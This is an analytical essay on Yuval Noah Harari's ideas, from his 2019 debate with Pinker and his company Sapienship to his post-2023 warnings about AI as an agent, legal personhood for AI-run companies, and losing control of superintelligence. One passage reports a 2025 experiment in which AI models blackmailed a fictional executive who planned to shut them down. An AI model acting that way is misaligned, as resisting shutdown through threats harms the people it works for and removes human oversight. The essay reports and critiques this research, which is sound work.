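Pinker raised the historical objection with Harari in September 2019, when the two filmed a conversation in a Kyiv hotel during a conference. In *1984*, George Orwell imagined telescreens watching people in their homes. Pinker said that governments could have installed a camera in every room decades ago, but that Western governments had not. He thought they had little interest in doing so, and that in a democracy enough people would have resisted. Harari replied that nobody could have processed the footage, since the KGB could never have hired enough agents. He said that AI removes that limit, and that this was already happening in China and Israel. Pinker answered that these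 were the problems of totalitarian societies and occupying powers: "The key is how to prevent your society from being China". Harari suggested that only the inability to process so much data might have protected societies from authoritarianism.

Harari's argument is stronger here. If the cameras would have been useless, their absence doesn't show that democratic resistance works. But Pinker had another example. Psychologists have known for seventy years that simple statistical models, which a clerk could calculate by hand, make better medical decisions than human intuition. Similar models could have predicted job performance or which offenders would reoffend. They were cheap and effective, yet people were willing to ignore them. Harari replied only that "seventy years isn't a long time", which would excuse almost any forecast that had not yet come true. He could have given a better answer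 by citing credit scores, since lenders handed many decisions to formulas long ago and most borrowers put up with it.

### Three threats and no policies

Harari lists three main threats to humanity: nuclear war, ecological collapse and technological disruption. He says he got the habit of making lists from his students, who "like short lists". He considers terrorism, migration and poverty lesser worries.

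Harari stressed technology partly because his audiences already knew about the other two threats, nuclear war and climate change. Another reason, he told Pinker, was that "there is absolutely no agreed goal" with AI and bioengineering, whereas people at least agree on preventing the other two, since nobody says they favour nuclear war or want more climate change.

His remedy was global cooperation. At Davos he used the example of the football World Cup, where France and Croatia compete fiercely but can play only because both accept the same rules. Harari concluded that good nationalists must also be globalists. He did not say what the rules for AI should be. When Parker asked him how politicians should respond, Harari said of the answer, "I don't think it will come from me", and doubted that taking three years off to read and meditate would change that.

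Harari worried about losing his standing with part of his audience. He told Parker that his team was very careful about endorsing anything, even a petition, and that campaigning for a party would use up his credibility. Parker thinks this caution was partly meant to protect Harari's brand. He also suggests that technology executives liked Harari because they preferred thinking about the distant future to rewriting their privacy policies. Harari said he did not set out to be a threat to them, and that much of what they did was good.

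It was reasonable for a historian to admit that he had no policy for AI, and from 2023 Harari did propose specific rules. But while he was modest about remedies, he was quite confident about the future. He often denies making predictions, yet in 2019 he told Reuven Rivlin, Israel's president, that he could "pretty much assure" him there would be no *Homo sapiens* in two hundred years. The headline on Klein's interview *Yuval Harari*, from the time of *Homo Deus*, had put the end of human dominance three hundred years away.

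### Knowing oneself

Harari's advice for individuals came from his own practice of Vipassana meditation. He argued that if companies and governments are trying to learn a person's weaknesses, that person should learn them first. "Freedom depends to a large extent on how much you know yourself", he told a Ukrainian reporter. The journalist Nicholas Thompson interviewed Harari and Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, together. He wrote in *When Tech Knows You Better Than You Know Yourself* that both men spoke about how people could make themselves harder to hack.

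In *21 Lessons* Harari presents meditation as a way to investigate the mind as well as calm it. Times Higher Education quotes him calling meditation a "valuable tool in the scientific toolkit". A meditator watches a feeling come and go without assuming that it is true, so this is not quite a return to the flesh-witness, who treats what he felt as a revelation.

The advice may help against manipulation, because someone who notices that a video is making him angry can put the phone down before he shares it. It does much less against surveillance, since the North Korean with the bracelet could understand her anger perfectly and still go to the gulag. Harari told Parker that there was no chance of getting eight billion people to meditate, and that those who tried could easily become self-absorbed.

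### Sapienship

In 2019 Harari and Yahav founded Sapienship, which the Hebrew University calls a "social impact company", describing its aim rather than its legal form. Parker visited that year and found a for-profit business with a staff of twelve. It still mostly supported Harari's writing and speaking, but had taken on some of the ambitions of a think tank. Magzter's *A Brief History of Yuval Noah Harari*, the opening of a later profile in *The Atlantic*, puts the staff at about 15.

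Yahav is the company's president, and in 2022 Friedensnews listed Naama Avital as its chief executive. Yahav produced non-profit theatre before he became Harari's agent, and he brought the same drive to selling the books abroad and negotiating over conferences. He indicated to Parker that Harari's fee in Kyiv was more than twice the $150,000 Donald Trump received for a short video appearance at the same event in 2015. "I write the books and give talks", Harari said. "Itzik is doing basically everything else." According to the Democracy & Culture Foundation, the couple gave $1 million to the World Health Organization's solidarity fund in 2020, during the pandemic.

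Sapienship's stated purpose has become broader. An early World Economic Forum biography of Harari described the company's mission as focusing attention on the three threats. By March 2026 its home page, *Focus on our shared humanity*, said the mission was to tell "the story we all share" to promote trust and cooperation. The newer mission fits the theory of cooperation in *Sapiens*.

Sapienship's current work is mostly education. Its Sapienship Lab offers teachers free videos, quizzes and group activities, and *Unstoppable Us*, a series of four illustrated children's books, covers history from the first humans to AI. It also offers an explainer on the dangers of AI, *AI – The Alien Among Us*. The company supports local groups that try to help Israelis and Palestinians see each other as human again.

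### An algorithm on the board and a Russian edition

When Parker visited, the mission statement on the office noticeboard included the advice "Learn to distinguish reality from illusion". Parker then asked Harari about his claim in *Homo Deus* that a Hong Kong venture-capital firm appointed an algorithm called VITAL to its board in 2014. The article Harari cites in his footnote makes clear that the firm made no such appointment and that the press release was a lure for "gullible" outlets. Harari seemed untroubled and said that his larger point about the advance of AI still held. It may well hold, but a publicity stunt doesn't support his claim that algorithms were already taking positions of authority.

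The dispute over *21 Lessons* did him more harm. In July 2019 readers noticed that the Russian translation left out criticism of Vladimir Putin's government. Harari had agreed to replace a discussion of Russian falsehoods about the annexation of Crimea with a passage about false statements by Trump. The columnist Leonid Bershidsky called this cowardice in the *Moscow Times*.

Harari replied that he had to choose between changing a few examples and not publishing in Russia at all. He thought it important to reach Russian readers, and said the book was still very critical of the regime without naming names. He said he would not write lies or add praise. He had not approved every change, and had not known that the translation changed "husband" to "partner" in the dedication. Deborah Harris, the agent who had sold *Sapiens* abroad, told him and Yahav that it would not have happened if she had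 been in charge: "You don't give them an inch."

His defence is fair for most of the book but weaker for the chapter on post-truth, which he had agreed to change. With Trump in Putin's place, a reader in Moscow could finish the chapter thinking post-truth was mainly an American problem.

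## AI as an agent: Harari's warnings since 2023

### How AI became his main subject

In a 2024 conversation transcribed by The Singju Post, Harari recalled that when *Homo Deus* came out in English in 2016, AI had looked to him like a "tiny cloud on the horizon" that might take decades or even centuries to arrive. He said the storm was now more or less overhead. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. The machines in *Homo Deus* mostly collected data and made decisions, but ChatGPT could also use language. Harari had argued in *Sapiens* that humans rule the world because of what they can do with language.

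In March 2023 Harari signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies. It asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. No major laboratory did. A month later, in the *Economist* essay *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system*, he wrote that people had always feared machines that would kill, enslave or replace them by physical means. He thought the danger now came from AI's ability to produce language, which he called the operating system of civilisation. That spring he also spoke at a conference on the ecological crisis, where he acknowledged its subject and then talked about AI (Harari, *AI And The Future Of Humanity*, 2023).

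Harari soon began working with people who build the technology. He co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* with 24 others, including Daniel Kahneman and the lead authors, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the founders of modern AI research. The paper appeared online in October 2023 and in *Science* in May 2024. It warned that companies were building systems that pursue goals on their own, and that people could lose control of such systems permanently. It called for companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and for governments to be ready to halt development if a system showed dangerous abilities. These proposals were much more specific than anything Harari had proposed at Davos.

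His affiliations also changed. The World Economic Forum lists him as a Distinguished Research Fellow at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. He also sits on the board of LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025 to develop safer kinds of AI. In October 2025 he signed a second statement from the Future of Life Institute. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI much more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

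### What *Nexus* adds to *Sapiens*

*Nexus* (2024) is Harari's history of information networks from the Stone Age to AI. He argues that more information does not necessarily bring people closer to the truth, because information mainly connects people, and a falsehood can often do this as well as a fact. One of his examples is the printing press, which spread a best-selling manual for hunting witches, while Copernicus's book on the planets failed to sell out its first print run of about 400. Harari credits institutions that look for their own mistakes, such as courts and scientific journals, with protecting people from error.

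Copernicus's book sold badly but still reached the readers who mattered. The astronomer Owen Gingerich spent decades tracking down surviving copies and found many of them full of notes by other astronomers. This complicates Harari's example, but his main point still holds, since those readers belonged to the kind of self-correcting network he describes.

*Nexus* takes from *Sapiens* the idea that strangers cooperate by believing the same stories, and adds that the storyteller no longer has to be human. A clay tablet or a printed book could carry a story from one person to another, but it couldn't compose a new story or decide who should read it. AI can do both, so Harari treats it as a new member of the network. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about the book, he described AI as an alien agent.

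### Tools and agents

Harari adopted the word "agent" gradually. His *Economist* essay still refers to "AI tools", and in September 2023 he called AI "the first tool in history" of its kind (Fortune, 2023). By the time of *Nexus*, he was insisting that AI isn't a tool.

He often explains the difference with a coffee machine. A machine that makes an espresso at the press of a button is following a fixed procedure, even if it is sold as AI. It becomes AI, in his sense, if it learns its owner's habits and decides for itself what to make. The distinction doesn't depend on how powerful the technology is. An atom bomb can destroy a city, but people decided whether and where to use it, he told the Buenos Aires Times. In July 2026 he gave El País the example of a drone with AI on board, which could choose between two buildings and might even invent a new weapon. He also cited AlphaGo, the Google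 program that beat the world's leading Go players with moves that no human had taught it.

Harari's definition combines several abilities that don't always occur together. A 1990s chess computer chose its moves without learning anything. A chatbot adapts within a conversation, but its trained parameters usually stay fixed until the company trains a new version, so "learn and change by itself" describes it only loosely. But it does make decisions, and programs that work on a task for hours choose many steps that nobody specified.

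A more awkward problem is that Harari's wording can hide the person who put the AI on the drone and let it choose the target, much as his account of algorithms hid people in *Homo Deus*. He could answer that an assassin still makes decisions, even though the man who hired him is guilty of murder. That is a good answer, but it implies that people grant agency to a machine, in varying degrees. LawZero's research depends on this. Bengio wants to build an AI that predicts and explains without having goals of its own, which would be pointless to attempt if every AI were an agent by nature.

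Harari goes further and says that AI agents can acquire "the will to survive" and have learned to lie. There is some evidence that AI models can act this way. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, placed models from several developers in a fictional firm and gave them access to its email. Many of the models blackmailed an executive who planned to shut them down. The researchers had arranged the scenario to leave few other options, and the models were trained on human writing, which includes many stories about characters who fight for their lives. The experiment doesn't show that the models have a will to survive, though whether they do would probably matter little to an executive they blackmailed in a real firm.

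### Everything made of words

Harari gave the whole argument at Davos on 22 January 2026. Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026) has the transcript. He started from the theory of cooperation in *Sapiens*. He argued that laws, books and religions consist of words, and that AI now puts words in order better than many people do. He concluded that "anything made of words will be taken over by AI", which would not require robots to use physical force.

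The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises alone. However well drafted, a statute isn't law until a parliament passes it, and a contract doesn't bind anyone who hasn't signed it. Harari himself explained this in *Sapiens*, where Peugeot exists because people accept a legal procedure. The procedure uses words, but it has force only because people accept it. Someone who is brilliant with words therefore gains power over an institution only by persuading the people in it or by being given their work to do.

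His example of Judaism has the same gap. He told the Davos audience that Judaism gives final authority to words in books, and that an AI, unlike any human, can remember all those books. But Bar-Ilan University in Israel has kept a searchable database of rabbinic rulings since the 1960s. It has held far more text than any rabbi could memorise, and rabbis use it without giving it authority over them. An AI, unlike a database, can argue a case, but it would still need a congregation willing to accept its ruling.

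Much therefore depends on how well AI can win people over. Harari told the same audience that an AI can pretend to love, and that after reading countless love poems it can describe the feeling better than any poet or lover. Online romance scammers have used such words to take large sums of money from their victims. A parliament is harder to win over than an individual, because its members argue with one another and some gain by exposing a deception.

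### Immigrants and bureaucrats

At Davos, Harari compared AIs to immigrants who travel at the speed of light and need no visas. People who oppose human immigration say immigrants take jobs, change the culture and may be disloyal. Harari isn't sure this is true of all human immigrants but thinks it will "definitely be true" of AIs, which will probably be loyal to a company or government in the United States or China.

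The comparison is vivid, but it makes AI seem harder to keep out than it is. In 2023 Italy's data-protection authority got OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from the country for about a month, and China blocks many foreign services permanently. AI is closer to an import that a government can inspect or refuse. The difficulty is economic, because a country that refuses AI may fall behind. Harari has raised this problem, asking whether other countries will let American AIs in if they invent financial products that nobody can understand, or cut themselves off from American finance.

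Irene Tracey, the Oxford neuroscientist who chaired the session, wasn't sure people would stop valuing human work, since they still watch the Olympics although cars are faster than sprinters. Harari replied that people always knew cheetahs could outrun them, so they defined themselves by their thinking, not their speed. He asked whether she would follow a human financial adviser with a life story or an AI with better advice. His argument works better for investments, where the client only wants the return, than for books, because readers often care who wrote them and what the author went through.

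He was also inconsistent about how far AI has advanced. In his speech he said that AI already thinks better than many people, at least at putting words in order. A few minutes later he told Tracey that "at the present moment, we still think better". He may have meant judgement the second time, but if so, judgement is more than putting words in order, which weakens his forecast about everything made of words.

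Harari addressed some of this in Oxford on 21 May, when he gave the Tanner Lecture on Human Values at Linacre College. In *AI has hacked the code of human civilization*, Video Highlight's summary of the recording, he responds to people who think AI succeeds only in narrow settings such as chess and would be helpless in a jungle. He says a banker would be fairly helpless there too, and that bankers and lawyers are powerful because people built an environment of files and rules in which their skills count. He compares humans, who have filled their environment with data, to the microbes that filled the early atmosphere with oxygen and made it habitable for other creatures. The lecture's description calls AIs "native bureaucrats", at home in this environment from the start.

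This is a better argument than the one from Davos because it explains how the handover could happen. A bank can let software approve loans because it is cheap and accurate, without having to believe any of the software's output. After some years nobody at the bank remembers how to approve loans any other way, and a loan officer who could overrule the software but never does has still lost her power.

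### Companies without people

Harari ended his Davos speech by asking leaders whether they would recognise AIs as legal persons. A legal person is anything the law allows to own property, sue and be sued. Companies are legal persons in most countries, as are some rivers in New Zealand and some gods in India. Harari thinks this has been harmless until now because humans have always made the decisions for these legal persons, whereas an AI could make its own.

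Argentina's president, Javier Milei, took this up sooner than Harari expected. According to RealClearWorld's *Milei's AI Gamble* (2026), Milei published a column in the *Financial Times* on 3 June proposing a new category of "non-human corporations" run by AI agents or robots. These could have human shareholders but wouldn't need them. Milei compared the idea to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602. He called limited liability "a precondition for their existence", as quoted in The Nerve.

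Harari replied in the same newspaper on 8 June. In the Italian version, *Se l’intelligenza artificiale guida le aziende*, Harari (2026) writes that such a company could, with no human involved, own property, hire staff, sue people and donate to political campaigns. He expects these companies to be very good at finding legal loopholes, and thinks it would be hard to stop them from breaking the law. La Nación (2026) reports that he compares legal personhood to an all-purpose key that would also open the financial and political systems.

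Milei's office answered ten days later with a communiqué, *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Presidencia de la Nación, 2026). It quotes *Sapiens*, where Harari lists the limited company "among humanity's most ingenious inventions". According to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework*, Milei also argued that recognition would make AI-run firms easier to regulate.

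The quotation is a fair criticism, and the point about regulation has some merit. A registered company has a name and assets that a court can seize, whereas an AI trading anonymously online may have neither. But limited liability as *Sapiens* describes it protects investors from the company's debts. It doesn't protect a director who commits fraud, and the fear of prison keeps many directors honest. A court could still fine or dissolve a company with no humans, but nobody in it would fear prison. Argentina could get most of what Milei wants by registering AI-run companies and requiring a human to answer for each of them. Harari is right to reject Milei's insistence that no human is needed.

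### Ten years, and who trusts whom

In August Harari and Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of *The Economist*, discussed an interview that Elon Musk had given the magazine. Musk had said that AI would be in control within ten years and that money would disappear. In ИноСМИ's Russian translation, *ИИ нас победит* (2026), Harari agrees that this will happen if the AI race continues, but calls talk of inevitability irresponsible, especially from the richest man in the world. He also notes that Musk fears a civil war in Britain in twenty years, which is hard to square with his prediction that AI will be in control in ten.

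According to the Russian site's summary, humanity could lose control as early as 2028. El Mostrador's *Harari y la inteligencia artificial* (2026) quotes a milder claim from him, that we might have passed "some critical thresholds" by then. His most defensible answer came in October, when the journalist Maria Ressa asked him how much time was left and he said that nobody has any idea.

Minton Beddoes asked whether people would lose trust in the financial system, as they did in 2008, if AI made it incomprehensible. Harari thinks they will move their trust from people to machines. He points to readers who despise journalists but take their news from whatever a social-media algorithm selects. His other example is cryptocurrency, which in the Russian text he describes as essentially money that AI created. This is wrong by his own definition of AI, because Bitcoin runs on rules that a human programmer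 wrote and, like the ordinary coffee machine, doesn't learn or decide anything. People who prefer it to banks are trusting a fixed procedure, perhaps because it can't make decisions.

Errors like this add to doubts about whether Harari knows enough about the technology. He calls his own path to AI unexpected, according to MedBound Times' *Historian Yuval Noah Harari Cautions*. The historian Daniel Immerwahr writes that Harari doesn't use a smartphone and may be, after the Dalai Lama, the world-famous person "who is least online". But people can understand software without using a smartphone, and Bengio and Hinton share Harari's fear of losing control of AI. Their names on a joint paper lend support only to the claims in that paper, not to his own claims about religion or cryptocurrency.

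Other critics accept his premise but doubt his forecasts. Žižek (2026), in *HARARI'S 2030s*, agrees that language is starting to act independently of humans, but expects the world of 2030 to be unrecognisable even to people who believe Harari's description of it.

### Chickens and babies

Harari met Ressa on 5 October at the Union Chapel in London, in front of about 900 people. Carole Cadwalladr, who had interviewed him in 2015, hosted the event. Her news site, The Nerve, published an extract as *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026). In it, he says "there is no example of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one", in history or in evolution. Chickens don't control humans, and he expects the gap between humans and AI to be at least as wide as the gap between chickens and humans.

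This is false as a general law. Hinton often points out that a baby has considerable control over its mother, because she can't bear to hear it cry. The parasite *Toxoplasma* has no intelligence, yet it makes infected mice less afraid of cats, in which it breeds. Clever ministers have also served dull kings for centuries, though Harari could say that the gap in intelligence between minister and king is too small to count.

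His own examples don't depend on intelligence either. At Davos he told the story, part myth, of Vortigern, the British king who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries against the Picts and Scots and lost the country to them. The mercenaries won because they fought better and the Britons were divided, not because they were cleverer. According to the theory in *Sapiens*, humans control chickens because humans can cooperate in large numbers. If that theory is right, people should worry most about AIs that can cooperate on a large scale, and a million mediocre machines might be more dangerous than a single brilliant one.

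The exceptions offer limited comfort because, although evolution gave mothers a strong desire to look after babies, nobody has shown how to give an AI a comparable desire and be sure that the AI has it. Harari would be justified in saying that the weaker party has never kept control by outwitting the stronger, and that people don't yet know a reliable alternative.

### What he wants done

In 2020 Harari told Parker that the answer for politicians would probably not come from him, but he now offers several. He told the London audience that he doesn't advocate stopping AI, which can do a lot of good in medicine and transport. He wants companies to use the AI they have and give up the race to superintelligence, which he calls "ideological, almost religious".

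This is hard to reconcile with his claim that AI is an agent and never a tool. If that were true of all AI, the systems already in hospitals would be dangerous for the same reason as the ones he wants to prevent. When he signed the superintelligence statement, he recommended "controllable AI tools" instead, so he evidently thinks such tools are possible. His policy makes sense if agency comes in degrees and companies can choose how much of it to build.

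Since his *Economist* essay, Harari has called for a law requiring AIs to disclose that they are AIs, and he compares fake humans to counterfeit money. California has required some bots to identify themselves since 2019, and the European Union's AI Act contains a similar duty. Such rules protect people from fraud and from bots posing as friends, but they would do little against open persuasion, since people can know that an argument comes from a chatbot and still find it convincing.

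The other rule is that no country should grant AIs legal personhood. This is his best proposal, because it is easy to state and a legislature can follow it without passing a law. It also closes the gap in his argument about words, since an AI without legal personhood can't own a bank, however well it writes. Harari raised the proposal's weakness himself at Davos. If the United States recognised companies run by AIs, other countries would have to decide whether to trade with them, and he hasn't said how they could realistically refuse.

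In November he talked with Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and now runs AI at Microsoft. They had debated before, in The Economist's *Yuval Noah Harari and Mustafa Suleyman on the future of AI* (2023), whose announced topics included whether AI will ever have agency. Microsoft's magazine, The Humanist Review, published the new conversation as *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026).

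Harari and Suleyman agree on more than their jobs would suggest. Suleyman has argued that companies should build AI for people, not to be a person, and Harari told an audience at Davos that there was "zero evidence" that AIs feel anything. But in November 2025 Suleyman announced that Microsoft would work towards what he calls humanist superintelligence, meaning extremely capable AI that stays within limits set by people. He says he also rejects a race, so the two mainly disagree about whether anyone can make those limits hold. If Harari is right about the chickens, nobody can build what Suleyman describes, and even if he is wrong, Microsoft still has to find out how to make a superintelligence care about people as reliably as a mother cares about her baby.
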